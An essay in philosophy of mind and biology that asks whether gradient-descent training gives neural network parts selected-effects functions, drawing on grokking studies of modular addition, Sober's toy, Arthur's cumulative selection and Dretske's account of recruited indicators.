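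Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, responds to this objection by arguing that selective breeding is biased too. Breeders influence what the next generation is like, yet breeding still fits the standard conditions for evolution by selection. But a dog breeder decides which dogs mate, not which new mutations the puppies have, and the puppies the breeder rejects also exist. Breeding shows that someone with a purpose can do the selecting, but it doesn't show whether the variation can be directed.

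The formula for the gradient suggests a better reply. A step of gradient descent corresponds to a whole generation, including both the mutations and the selection among them, rather than to a single mutation. In the example with two variants, the mutations went equally in both directions, and the average weight rose only because the better variant counted for more. Similarly, the average traits of a finch population can move steadily in a useful direction while the mutations remain random. Gradient descent lacks a separate stage at which useless variants exist, so this objection is largely the same as the earlier one about losers.

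The gradient also gives only local information, which is less than the word "directed" suggests. From the slope at w = 1, we can tell that a slightly higher weight would do better, but not that the best weight is 3. With a complicated loss, a step that helps now may lead away from a much better solution further off, and natural selection has the same limitation.

### One network and nothing copied

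In a forum post, *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, Raymond Douglas distinguishes two ways something can become good at achieving an outcome. It may act on predictions about how to achieve the outcome, as a hacker does when looking for a way into a secure system. Or a process may have selected its behaviour because that behaviour achieved the outcome, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. He lists gradient descent on Atari games as selective, and a Connect Four program that searches ahead through possible moves as predictive. He points out that a selected thing can reliably reach an outcome without intending it, and may stop reaching it in new circumstances.

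A commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no real competition. Another replied that it selects among all the possible small steps by comparing their effects on the loss. This reply uses "selects" very loosely. A person who calculates the shortest route to the station has also, in a sense, compared possible routes, but they are predicting. Gradient descent makes a very short-range prediction about how the loss will respond to a small change in the weights. The networks it produces may still have the features that Douglas associates with selection, since a unit can come to help with pandas without anything having planned it. His distinction is about how to interpret the products of selection and prediction, and it does not require the strict sense of selection that some theories of function need.

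The lack of a population is probably a weaker objection than the lack of rivals. Whitelam and colleagues needed only one network at a time, and they state that "a population of individuals is not required" for the result. A program altered the network, then either kept the change or undid it. In each round, though, either the old version or the new one still lost. The objection is strongest against Garson, whose 2024 definition requires individuals that share a resource. He could look for such individuals among the parts of one network, which may compete with each other even if the network has no competitors.

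Copying raises a different difficulty. Successive versions of a weight are copies in Millikan's loose sense, since a different earlier weight would have led to a different later one. This sense is too easy to satisfy to be of much use here, because even a boulder resembles yesterday's boulder because of what yesterday's was like. A direct proper function also depends on why the later item exists. In gradient descent, every version of the network has exactly one successor, however well or badly it did, so its success affects only how that successor differs from it.

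It may be more promising to look for copies in what the network does on each run. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models' training meets the requirement of theories on which an inner state can represent something only if it came from a selective, evolution-like process. The inner states here are activations, the temporary patterns of activity a network produces as it processes an input. Training changes the weights, which then produce similar activations for similar inputs. Two activations in response to two pandas could therefore belong to a family, as hearts built by copied genes do on Millikan's theory. To establish that the family has a function, one would still have to show that the weights behind it are as they are because earlier activations helped with the task.

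### Selection with a single lottery ticket

Arthur's account of selection drops both populations and reproduction. He wants to explain how some things can become well adapted although they don't leave offspring in the usual way, such as Pando, a huge grove of quaking aspen that grows from a single root system. He says that a system undergoes cumulative selection if

- its features vary randomly over time
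- some of its states last longer than others
- how long the current state lasts is similar to how long recent states lasted.

He calls these variation, differential persistence and memory. A system that changes to a less lasting state soon changes again, while one that changes to a more lasting state stays there longer. The system therefore spends most of its time in lasting states, and memory allows it to reach very unusual ones by building on what it already has.

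His main illustration is a lottery with only one ticket, adapted from examples by Richard Dawkins and Karen Neander. In Neander's version the winning ticket has seven numbers, each between 1 and 30. If we erase the whole ticket and draw seven new numbers each time, we should expect to need 30⁷ draws, or about 22 billion. If we keep every number that matches and redraw only the others, we should expect to need about 76. Even if we can keep the numbers only in order from left to right, the figure is 204. For L numbers with b possible values each, Arthur's formulas are:

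| Method | Expected number of draws |
|---|---|
| Redraw everything | b^L |
| Keep matches only in order | bL − (L − 1) |
| Keep any match | roughly b × (ln L + 0.58) |

Making more random guesses is a poor substitute for keeping the correct letters. In Dawkins's version the target is a phrase of 23 letters, and a billion searchers who each made a billion random guesses could expect to find a phrase of only about 12. One searcher who keeps the correct letters and guesses once a second would need about ten minutes to find all 23, even in the slower version where the letters must be found in order. But correct letters have to be fairly unlikely to be lost. Arthur also lets correct characters change back, and above a certain rate of loss the search becomes no better than random guessing.

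The lottery gives good reason to think that one thing can acquire complex features by repeated trial and retention, but it is less clear that gradient descent works like the lottery. Arthur argues that a network's weights vary randomly because each step uses a random selection of the training examples. Weights with a high loss tend to have steep slopes and so change quickly, while weights near the best values change slowly, so some states persist longer than others. Small steps provide the memory. He says he includes the example mostly to stimulate ideas, and it has problems.

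If a program uses all the training examples at every step, its choice of examples is no longer random. The one-weight network moves towards 3 with no randomness, so it would fail Arthur's first condition. It would be strange if a network's functions depended on whether its programmers had enough computer memory to process all the examples together. Weights can also persist without being successful, because a network can get stuck in a region where the loss is high but almost flat. Its weights would barely change, so they would count as well adapted by Arthur's definition.

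Arthur's conditions for cumulative selection also don't distinguish networks from thermostats. In a room with a thermostat, the temperature varies irregularly as people open doors, it changes gradually, and temperatures near the setting last longer than others. Arthur would probably accept this, because he includes a similar case, a model planet where black and white daisies keep the temperature steady by absorbing or reflecting sunlight. He does exclude the rocks on a beach, because erosion sorts them without producing new variation. Including the heated room isn't a problem if cumulative selection is only meant to explain how things become stable or complex, but if it were enough to confer a function, the room's temperature would have one.

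### Two networks with the same weights

In practice, gradient descent and an evolutionary method would rarely give a network the same weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients to adjust a language model, and finds that the two match in accuracy but differ in geometry. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, report that evolution strategies can make a model lose abilities it had before. Such differences show that the methods' average agreement over tiny changes is a poor guide to what a particular long run will produce, but they don't show that only one of the methods confers functions.

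The methods can also reward different things. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train a model on pairs of questions, one about a subject and one about the model's own knowledge of it. Each altered model answers both questions and gets a single reward for how well the two answers fit together. The paper argues that standard training cannot do this because it treats the questions as separate inputs. That limit comes more from the usual set-up than from gradients, since a programmer can define a loss on two outputs together. But if one network gets feedback on the fit between its answers and another gets feedback only on each answer separately, their parts may well have different functions, whichever method made the changes.

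Two networks could be trained on the same task, one by gradient descent and the other by repeated rounds of mutation and copying, and by coincidence end up with identical weights. They would then differ only in how they were trained. Selected-effects theorists cannot dismiss the idea that the networks differ in function, because they already hold that physically identical things can have different functions if their histories differ. On Kingsbury's test, the parts of the second network could have functions that the parts of the first lack, provided the copying produced real offspring. On Shea's account, both networks could have functions, because feedback on earlier outputs changed what each was disposed to do.

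Shea's verdict seems more reasonable if we want functions to explain why a part is there. Suppose both networks have a group of units that detects the dark patches around a panda's eyes, and in both the group developed because detecting these patches made the right label more likely. The explanation is the same except that one history also includes thousands of discarded networks. A theorist who thinks the discarded networks make the difference needs a reason beyond the fact that evolution usually works that way.

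Even if both methods count as selection, corresponding parts of the two networks might differ in function. In the evolved network, a group of units may have taken its present form through mutations that didn't affect the score and survived because they occurred in a winning offspring. In the network trained by gradient descent, the same group may have formed step by step because it reduced the error. The units would then detect the same patches in both networks, but only in the second would that detection explain why they are there.

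## Which parts of a network are selected, and which are by-products

If training selects anything in a network, it may select a single weight, a group of units (such as one that detects panda eyes), or the whole network. Only the selected item gets a function from training. Anything that merely comes along with that item is a by-product, even if it looks useful.

### Weights, circuits and whole networks

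Single weights are the easiest items to follow, because gradient descent calculates a slope for each of them. To a first approximation, a weight's share of the change in loss at one step is its slope multiplied by the distance it moves. Plain gradient descent moves it by minus the step size times the slope, so

share of the change in loss = −step size × gradient²

In the one-weight example, the first step had a slope of −4 and a step size of 0.1. The formula gives a change in loss of −1.6, and the loss actually fell by 1.44. Because the formula squares the slope, and a square is never negative, every weight that moves counts as having helped. If individual weights were the items with functions, hardly any of them would be by-products, and they would all have the same function of lowering the loss. This would not explain why one weight is for detecting pandas and another for detecting wheels.

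Circuits are better candidates. A circuit is a group of connected units that carries out an identifiable computation, so we can describe what it does without mentioning the loss and then ask whether doing that explains why it developed. We can ask the same about a feature, a pattern of activity that carries information about the input, such as whether it contains dark patches. Training changes features only by changing the weights that produce them, so the answer for a feature is usually the same as the answer for the circuit that produces it.

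An ordinary training run has only one whole network, which changes but doesn't compete with other networks. On Shea's account, it could still have the function of labelling pictures, because feedback on its labels shaped it. But we couldn't infer from this which of its parts contribute to that function, because a network can keep parts that don't, just as people with good hearts also passed on their chins.

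### Green balls and small balls

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained this problem in 1984 with a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes. Discs with holes in them divide the tube into levels. The holes get smaller towards the bottom, so if you shake the tube, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level. The smallest balls are all green, and no others are. Sober distinguishes selection *of* objects from selection *for* properties. Shaking the tube selects the green balls, but it selects for smallness rather than greenness, because size caused some balls to fall further than others.

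A trait's function is the effect it was selected for. Hearts that thump were selected, but they were selected for pumping, because only pumping helped their owners. A network can likewise end up with a feature that never lowered the loss, either because it was in the random starting weights or because it is a side effect of something that did lower the loss. A network can also contain vestiges, which are parts that lowered the loss early in training but no longer do.

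These distinctions are hard to apply to a large network, because we rarely know what its parts compute. Researchers understand the parts of small networks trained on arithmetic much better.

### A network that changed its method

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 positions, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 goes once round with 13 left over. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. They also shrank every weight by a small fraction of its size at each training step, a procedure called weight decay.

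The network soon got all the training sums right but failed on sums it hadn't been trained on, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network adds. It places each number n at an angle of 2πkn/113 on a circle, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. For each possible answer c, the network calculates

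cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is 1 when c is correct and less than 1 otherwise. One frequency would barely be enough, since the best wrong answer would score about 0.998. The network added the scores from five frequencies, which agree on the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Taking any of the five out of the network's output made the loss much worse. Taking out everything except the five reduced an already tiny loss by 70 per cent. They then made the same two kinds of change to earlier versions of the network:

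| Phase | Passes through the training sums | Training loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

At first, the network did well on the training sums without relying on the five frequencies. It came to depend on them over the next 8,000 passes, although its scores on both training and unseen sums barely changed. Its scores on unseen sums suddenly improved only when the remains of the old method disappeared.

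Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a similar takeover in a different task, in which the network must multiply three hidden entries from a list of 40, each of them +1 or −1. By the end, six or eight of its 1,000 units were enough to reproduce its answers. The weights of those units had been about as large as the others' until shortly before the change, when they grew quickly while the rest shrank. They also showed that "memorising" doesn't quite describe the early stage. On the addition task, a network that had not yet grokked could already answer unseen sums whose reverse was in the training set, such as 71 + 55 when it had trained on 55 + 71.

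### What the winning circuit was selected for

Both methods answer the training sums correctly, so correct answers alone don't explain why one replaced the other. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the general circuit replaces the memorising one because it is more efficient, giving equally confident answers with smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each sum it stores, while a circuit that adds can handle new sums without larger weights. The researchers checked this by training networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. In these networks, the weight needed for a given level of confidence rose with the number of examples, but for the general circuit it didn't.

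With few enough examples, memorising should therefore be more efficient than using the general circuit. When a network that could already answer every sum was trained further on only a small subset of them, its accuracy on the other sums fell from perfect to almost zero. Memorisation had replaced the general circuit, even though that circuit had been getting the whole subset right.

To find out whether size or colour matters in Sober's toy, we would repaint the balls and shake again. The experiment here similarly changed which circuit could give right answers with smaller weights, and the network came to use that circuit. We can therefore say that there was selection for giving right answers with small weights.

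Training did not select for getting unseen sums right, because the training program never calculated a loss on them. But this ability is less incidental than the colour of the balls, because the circuit uses one method for every sum, which makes it efficient and also lets it get unseen sums right.

### Whether the circuits compete

Garson requires a population whose members share a resource, and the general and memorising circuits seem to share a limited amount of weight. Varma and colleagues write that training "reallocates" weight from one to the other, though the mathematics of weight decay suggests something slightly different.

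Suppose that the correct output is 3 and that two circuits contribute to it. The general circuit has weight a and adds 2a to the output, and the memorising circuit has weight b and adds only b. With a penalty on large weights,

loss = (3 − 2a − b)² + a² + b²

With only the memorising circuit present, the loss is lowest at b = 1.5. With both circuits present, it is lowest at a = 1 and b = 0.5. The general circuit reduces the memorising circuit's weight by two thirds because it leaves less error to correct. The two circuits do not share a fixed allowance of weight, since the penalty on b is b² whatever the value of a. Weight decay constantly shrinks every circuit, so a circuit lasts only if correcting the remaining error keeps strengthening it.

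The shared resource is therefore uncorrected error. This is an unusual resource, but the more of it one circuit corrects, the less is left for another. In this example, the losing circuit is weakened but remains. Varma and colleagues proved that in a more realistic model it may either remain weakened or disappear completely, depending on how output grows with weight.

It is less clear that a memorising circuit and a general one are "of the same type", as Garson's definition also requires. The frequencies are a better case. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied a clock with 59 positions, which allows 29 frequencies. All 29 are present at similar strengths in the random starting weights, and usually only three to five survive. A frequency that starts out stronger is more likely to survive, and they could make almost any frequency survive by strengthening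 it at the start. More frequencies survived when the network had more dimensions for representing each number.

The surviving frequencies also depend on each other. The network couldn't do the task with all but one frequency removed, and it needed three to bring its loss close to zero. Garson allows for this, because the populations in his account can include members that help each other.

However, something can start and finish strong without competing. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the frequencies within a unit grow independently and the one whose starting phases are best aligned always ends up largest. In that case, the frequencies would not be a population on Garson's definition, just as Lewontin's two strains of bacteria are not, and the largest would not gain a function by outgrowing the others.

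The proof treats the units as separate, though, while in a real network they all respond to the same remaining error. One of Ding and colleagues' experiments suggests that this matters. When they started a network with only the two frequencies that had become strongest in an earlier run, it solved the task with those two. When they started with two random frequencies, at least three were present at the end, so at least one new frequency had grown. Whether a new frequency grows seems to depend on how well the existing ones solve the task, which is good evidence that frequencies affect each other's chances of growing. But the task is very simple, so the result doesn't show that circuits in a large language model are as closely connected.

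### Whether the result depends on weight decay

Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without weight decay or something similar. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that other networks do, and guessed that gradient descent itself is somewhat biased toward efficient circuits. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic with no weight decay while their total weight went up, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists similar results going back to 2023. These results refute the claim that grokking requires shrinking weights, but not the claim that general circuits are more efficient, since a network's total weight can also rise because its answers are becoming more confident.

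Other recent work supports a large role for weight decay in grokking when training uses it. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports results consistent with weight decay being a main cause. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) finds that stronger weight decay tends to speed up grokking, though the trend was clear with only two of the three optimisers tested.

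*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares rules for changing a network's weights. Networks trained with several rules that don't follow the slope of the loss, including one that uses only its sign, fitted the training sums but never grokked. These networks kept a lot of weight in places where small changes didn't affect the training answers. Weight decay would normally have removed it, but a learning rule that doesn't follow the slope can hold it there. Feedback from errors put this weight in place, but its effect on the training answers doesn't explain why it remains. It is a by-product of the learning rule, so being shaped by feedback during training can't be enough to give a part of a network a function.

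Weight decay also removes vestigial circuits. Once a circuit stops reducing the error, training no longer offsets the decay of its weights, and the circuit fades. Without weight decay, it can remain indefinitely, like the emu's wings. If only recent selection gives a part its function, such a circuit no longer has one.

### What could show that training selected a part

Researchers often look for a feature by training a probe, a simple program that predicts the feature from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but it can be very weak evidence that the network learned the feature. Ding and colleagues' default network represented each of its 59 numbers with 128 random starting values. When there are at least as many random values per number as there are numbers, some weighted sum of the values will almost always give whatever result is chosen for each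 number. A probe could therefore read a perfect circle of any frequency out of the network before any training.

Information can also become easier or harder to read while the network's performance stays much the same. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes a network trained on sequences of brackets. When training continued without weight decay, a linear probe explained 99 per cent of the variation in how deeply the brackets were nested, compared with 85 per cent when weight decay continued. The network's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

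To find out whether the network uses a feature, we have to remove it and see what happens. This reveals the feature's causal-role function, which is what it contributes now, but not how it came to be there. Nanda and colleagues' network had a sixth frequency in the layer that represents the numbers, but the later layers hardly used it. We can't tell from this whether the frequency is a vestige of an earlier method or something that never helped at all.

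Checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training, can help to show whether the sixth frequency is a vestige. If removing it from an early checkpoint raised the loss, it probably is. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically work out the finished mechanism first and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. This is a good way to trace the mechanism's precursors, but it could easily miss a circuit that was important for a thousand steps and then vanished.

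Even a complete record of a circuit growing while the loss fell would not show which of the circuit's effects made it grow. To find out, we need to change the training and see whether it still favors the circuit, as Varma and colleagues did by removing training examples. Their result is the best evidence here that training selected part of a network for a particular effect.

### Choosing among whole models

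Developers rarely train just one network. They may try 20 runs with different settings or random starting weights, test the resulting networks on examples kept out of training, and keep the best. They may also save many checkpoints from one run and choose among those. The rejected networks really exist. If the company releases the chosen network, it makes many copies and may train later models from it, so this process can meet even Kingsbury's demand for repeated cycles of copying. Garson's shared resource could be the company's limited supply of computers.

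A developer who chooses between checkpoints can select for an ability that training ignores. The training program never tested the arithmetic network on unseen sums, but a developer who chooses a checkpoint by its score on those sums is selecting for the ability to solve them. The two processes can even conflict. Garson mentions that among water striders, a kind of insect, selection between individuals may favour sexual aggression while selection between groups acts against it. Similarly, training on a small subset of sums favours memorising, while a developer who checks the unseen sums would go back to a checkpoint from before the general circuit was lost.

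Choosing among finished models explains much less about how they work, however. Picking one run out of 20 provides at most about 4.3 bits of information, roughly the answers to four yes-or-no questions, which is far too little to specify a circuit for modular addition. Training built the circuit, and the developer's choice explains why a model with that circuit is the one in use.

A developer who chooses a model for one property also gets everything else in it. Another training run might have produced a model that adds just as accurately using five different frequencies, so a developer who picks a model for its accuracy doesn't pick it for using frequency 14. Likewise, if a company withdraws a model because it costs too much to run, circuits that were working perfectly disappear with it.

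## Dretske's account of indicators recruited by learning

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, the American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that an inner state gains a function when learning connects it to a movement, as long as the connection forms because of what the state indicates. This account of learned functions doesn't require rivals, copies or a population. Selected-effects theorists usually look for these, and an ordinary training run has at most some of them. Gradient descent forms connections in much the same way as Dretske described, and in a simple network we can calculate how much of a connection is due to what a unit indicates.

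### A bird that learns to eat red pellets

Smoke indicates fire, and tree rings indicate growth. According to Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Dretske holds that a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold given the state and some fixed background circumstances. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, illustrates the role of the background with Dretske's example of a doorbell, which indicates that someone is at the door in an ordinary neighbourhood but not in one where animals regularly press the button.

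On this definition an indicator can never be wrong. If the bell can ring with nobody there, its ringing doesn't indicate a visitor. Beliefs are often wrong, so Dretske needed more than indication to explain them, and he added function. A state that has the function of indicating something can fail to indicate it, just as a heart can fail to pump.

Butlin explains how learning provides the function with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. At first this state has no special connection with eating. The bird pecks at various things as it explores, some of them are red pellets, and the pellets taste good. A connection forms, and the visual state now causes the bird to peck and eat. This meets three conditions:

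1. The inner state goes with a condition in the world, here the presence of a red pellet.
2. The animal learns to make a certain movement when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with that condition.

Dretske called this recruitment. The third condition matters most. If a blow to the head happened to connect the same visual state to pecking, the bird would behave in the same way, but what the state indicates would not explain why the connection exists. The state would therefore not have the function of indicating pellets.

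Dretske also held that a recruited state is a simple belief, so that the bird in some sense thinks there is a red pellet in front of it. He identified a basic desire with the tendency to form such connections when a movement leads to a particular result. One can accept his account of the visual state's function without accepting that the bird has beliefs. When Butlin complains that Dretske's account implies that image classifiers are agents, he is objecting to the claims about belief and desire.

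### Triggering and structuring causes

For Dretske, a piece of behaviour is a process in which an inner state causes a movement, and it has two kinds of cause. The *triggering cause* of the bird's pecking is the pellet that has just rolled into view. The *structuring cause* is whatever made the bird respond to the sight of a pellet by pecking rather than preening, in this case its past learning. Dretske's later article *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) uses a computer as its example. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

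According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), critics often objected that Dretske had explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, when they wanted to know how a belief's content matters on each occasion. It is reasonable to want a theory of action to explain this. The objection matters less for a theory of function because functions belong to types of thing, as with Garson's zebra stripes.

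A thermostat shows why Dretske thought structuring causes were important. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes, closing a switch. In Ludwig's example, the heater comes on when the room falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the action of the person who connected the strip to the heater rather than to another appliance.

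On Dretske's account, the thermostat does not meet the same conditions as the bird, even though the manufacturer chose the strip because it indicates the temperature. He agreed that the strip has the function of indicating temperature, and even that it represents the temperature. But the strip's reliability affected the wiring only because the manufacturer knew about it and wanted to sell something that would keep a house warm. This particular strip need not have responded to a single change of temperature before it was wired in. Any reasons for the arrangement are the manufacturer's. The bird's visual state, by contrast, got its connection through what happened when the bird was in that state, and nobody had to know what the state indicated.

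### How training connects a unit to an output

A network that sorts pictures into pandas and others can be very small. Suppose it has a few inner units, each of which is either active (1) or inactive (0), and one output unit. The output unit adds up the weights of the active units and turns the total into a probability that the picture shows a panda:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of zero gives an output of 0.5. The target is 1 for a panda and 0 for anything else, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. With this loss, the slope with respect to the total is simply the output minus the target. Raising the weight from unit j raises the total only when j is active, so the slope for that weight is the same difference multiplied by j's activity. Gradient descent moves the weight the opposite way:

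change in weight from j = step size × (target − output) × activity of j

Now let half the pictures be pandas and let all the weights start at zero, so that every output is 0.5. The difference between target and output is then 0.5 for each panda and −0.5 for each other picture. Unit A is active on 90 per cent of pandas and 10 per cent of the rest. Pandas add 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 to its average change, and the other pictures take away 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025, leaving 0.2 times the step size. Unit B is active on half of each kind, so its two parts are both 0.125 and cancel. The same sum for two more units gives these results:

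| Unit | Active on pandas | Active on other pictures | Average first change ÷ step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.2 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 10% | 90% | −0.2 |
| D | 40% | 0% | 0.1 |

Unit C gets a negative weight, which means that training uses its activity as a sign that the picture is not a panda.

In this set-up, the average first change is exactly the step size times the covariance between the unit's activity and the correct answer. If A's activity had nothing to do with pandas, A would get no connection, as B shows. It is hard to think of a clearer case of Dretske's third condition. The calculation also shows which of A's responses earned the connection. Its responses to pandas strengthened it, and its responses to other pictures weakened it. If A has a function, then, it is to respond to pandas, and its response to a brown bear is an error. (Whether the function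 concerns pandas, dark patches or something else that goes with the label "panda" is a separate dispute.)

If A is the only useful unit, its weight levels off when the network gives "panda" a probability of 0.9 whenever A is active, because 90 per cent of the pictures that activate A show pandas.

The result for B holds only at the first step. Once A's weight has gone up, the network's probabilities for "panda" are slightly too high on average, and lowering the weight of any unit that is often active helps to correct this. If B is active at random and the step size is 1, B's weight changes by about −0.012 on average at the second step, compared with 0.175 for A's. Most networks have a separate adjustable number, called a bias, that can make this correction instead. With a bias, B's weight would eventually return to zero. Until then, B has a connection that it didn't get by indicating anything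 about the picture, so even here a connection made by gradient descent is not enough to show recruitment.

The table also shows that training doesn't follow Dretske's strict definition of indication. Only D indicates pandas in his sense, because only D is never active without one. Yet the first step changes A's weight twice as much as D's, even though A is wrong about one time in ten, because A is active on more than twice as many pandas. With further training and no weight decay, D's weight would keep rising after A's had levelled off, since no picture ever lowers it. But training connects a unit even when its activity doesn't guarantee a panda. Butlin's version of the conditions requires only a correlation, and this seems the better version for networks and probably for birds, which presumably sometimes peck at a red berry or a bit of plastic while learning.

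Loosening the definition creates a problem, because Dretske built his theory of representation on strict indication. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to produce representation by combining correlation with function fails, but that the way it fails points towards a better theory. The claim about A is only that correlation explains why A has its connection, and that this can be enough for a function even if a belief requires more.

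### When training also builds the indicator

The bird could see red pellets before it learned to eat them. Units A to D likewise had fixed responses to pictures, and training changed only the effects of those responses. In a deep network, which has several layers of units between input and output, training also changes how the units respond.

Take an inner unit that simply adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total. For the weight that connects input i to inner unit j, the rule is

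change = step size × (target − output) × weight from j to the output × activity of i

The new factor is the unit's own outgoing weight. Suppose input i responds to dark patches and is active on 80 per cent of pandas and 20 per cent of other pictures. Suppose also that the output is still close to 0.5. If unit j happens to start with an outgoing weight of 0.1, its weight from input i changes on average by about 0.015 times the step size, so the unit becomes more responsive to dark patches. If the outgoing weight starts at −0.1, the average change is about −0.015 times the step size, and the unit becomes less responsive. If the outgoing weight is zero, the unit's incoming weights don't change until the outgoing weight does.

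This reverses Dretske's order. The unit needn't have indicated anything at the start. It comes to respond to signs of pandas because it already has a connection, set at random, that raises the probability of "panda". Butlin says that AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions because its "panda" patterns correlate with pictures of pandas, so training tends to preserve the weights through which those patterns cause the "panda" output. That describes late training well, when the patterns already exist, but it doesn't explain how they formed.

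The damage to the account is probably limited. Once the unit responds even slightly more to pandas than to other pictures, the earlier rule strengthens its outgoing weight for that reason, which in turn makes training improve the unit's responses faster. After thousands of steps, much of the connection's strength may come from changes that depended on what the unit indicated at the time. The random start explains why this unit, rather than its neighbour, came to have that role.

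It is less clear what the unit's job is. Early in training, it may have responded to dark patches of any kind, and later to the arrangement of patches on a panda's face. Dretske's learner has the same indicator throughout, so he didn't need to say which stage determines the job. Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith hold that only recent selection matters, which would suggest the later stage.

Animals are fairly similar in this respect. In Wiesel and Hubel's experiments, what the kittens saw helped to determine how their neurons responded, so they did not begin with a finished visual system that only had to be connected to behaviour. Developers, however, can produce Dretske's simple case by taking a network that can already process pictures, keeping its inner layers fixed and training only the last set of weights to pick out pandas.

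Deep networks may even help with one of Ludwig's objections, which is that a belief has no single effect on behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may insult you back, hit you, plan revenge or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. If learning recruits a state to cause one movement, what the state indicates can't explain why it later causes a different movement. Dretske could say that learning recruits the state to act in combination with other states, but Ludwig replies that simple reinforcement can't explain this and doubts that there is a coherent substitute.

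Backpropagation looks like at least part of a substitute. An inner unit in a deep network usually sends its activity to many later units, and its effect on the output depends on what else those units receive. The slope for each weight reflects all of this for the current picture. Training can therefore adjust a unit to help with "panda" when one group of units is active and with "skunk" when another is. Ludwig also worries that reinforcement depends only on the stimuli that reach the animal, not on the distant conditions its inner states are supposed to be about. Gradient descent doesn't remove this worry, since training gives the network only pixels and labels.

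### Whether a made thing can learn

Butlin reads Dretske (1993), *Can intelligence be artificial?*, as arguing that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible. On this reading, a genuinely intelligent system must have learned the connections that govern what it does, and an artificial system cannot be a product of learning.

The argument works against a program in which engineers wrote the rule linking inner states to outputs. However complicated the rule is, such a program is in the same position as the thermostat. The argument doesn't work against a network whose engineers chose the layout and the learning rule but left the weights to training. Although the network is artificial, nobody put the connection from A to "panda" there. Butlin finds Dretske's claim surprising, because *Explaining Behavior* itself mentions learning in connectionist systems, the neural networks of the time. The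 usual grounds for calling a process learning apply to training, since the system changes systematically in response to feedback and the changes improve its performance, though someone could still deny that this is learning in the right sense.

*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply published alongside Dretske's paper, distinguishes between a system acquiring a state that already represents something and a state coming to represent something. A machine could have a state from the beginning that comes to represent something only later, through the machine's interaction with its surroundings. Engineers could therefore "pre-load" a machine with states that are bound to acquire particular contents. The developers who keep the inner layers fixed do something close to this. They can expect a unit that responds to black and white fur to get a connection to "panda", but on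 Dretske's account the unit doesn't have the function of indicating pandas in this network until training makes that connection.

### Why learning should count for more than design or evolution

A second bird might hatch with the same connection between the sight of a red pellet and pecking, because its ancestors benefited from eating such pellets. Dennett (1991) raised this kind of difficulty in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*. As Butlin puts the objection, it isn't clear why learning has to establish the match between a condition, an inner state and a behaviour, when evolution or a designer could do so too.

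One answer is that without a requirement of learning, far too many things would count as acting for reasons. A thermostat would, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske used as an example. Its flowers change colour at the height of summer, so it must contain some state that correlates with the season and causes the change. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying, and he is right, because it gives no reason for drawing the line where Dretske wanted it.

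Butlin thinks it may help to require that agents be autonomous, in a sense he takes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook of artificial intelligence. A system is autonomous to the extent that it doesn't depend on its designers' knowledge or, more generally, on information that went into its initial form. The thermostat depends entirely on what its manufacturer knew about metal strips. The panda network began with weights of zero, which contain no information about which units respond to pandas. The people who labelled the pictures did contribute knowledge, but only of which pictures showed pandas. They did not know, or need to know, that A was active on most of those pictures.

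Another possible answer builds on Garson's doubt about whether selection explains why one particular zebra has stripes. If it doesn't, then evolution explains why birds of a certain species eat red pellets, but not why this bird does. The learner's own visual state indicated pellets before the connection formed and contributed to forming it, whereas the hatchling's had never indicated a pellet by then and so couldn't have contributed. How much this difference matters depends on whether we are asking about one bird or about its species. The answer also won't persuade philosophers who think that selection can explain the traits of individuals.

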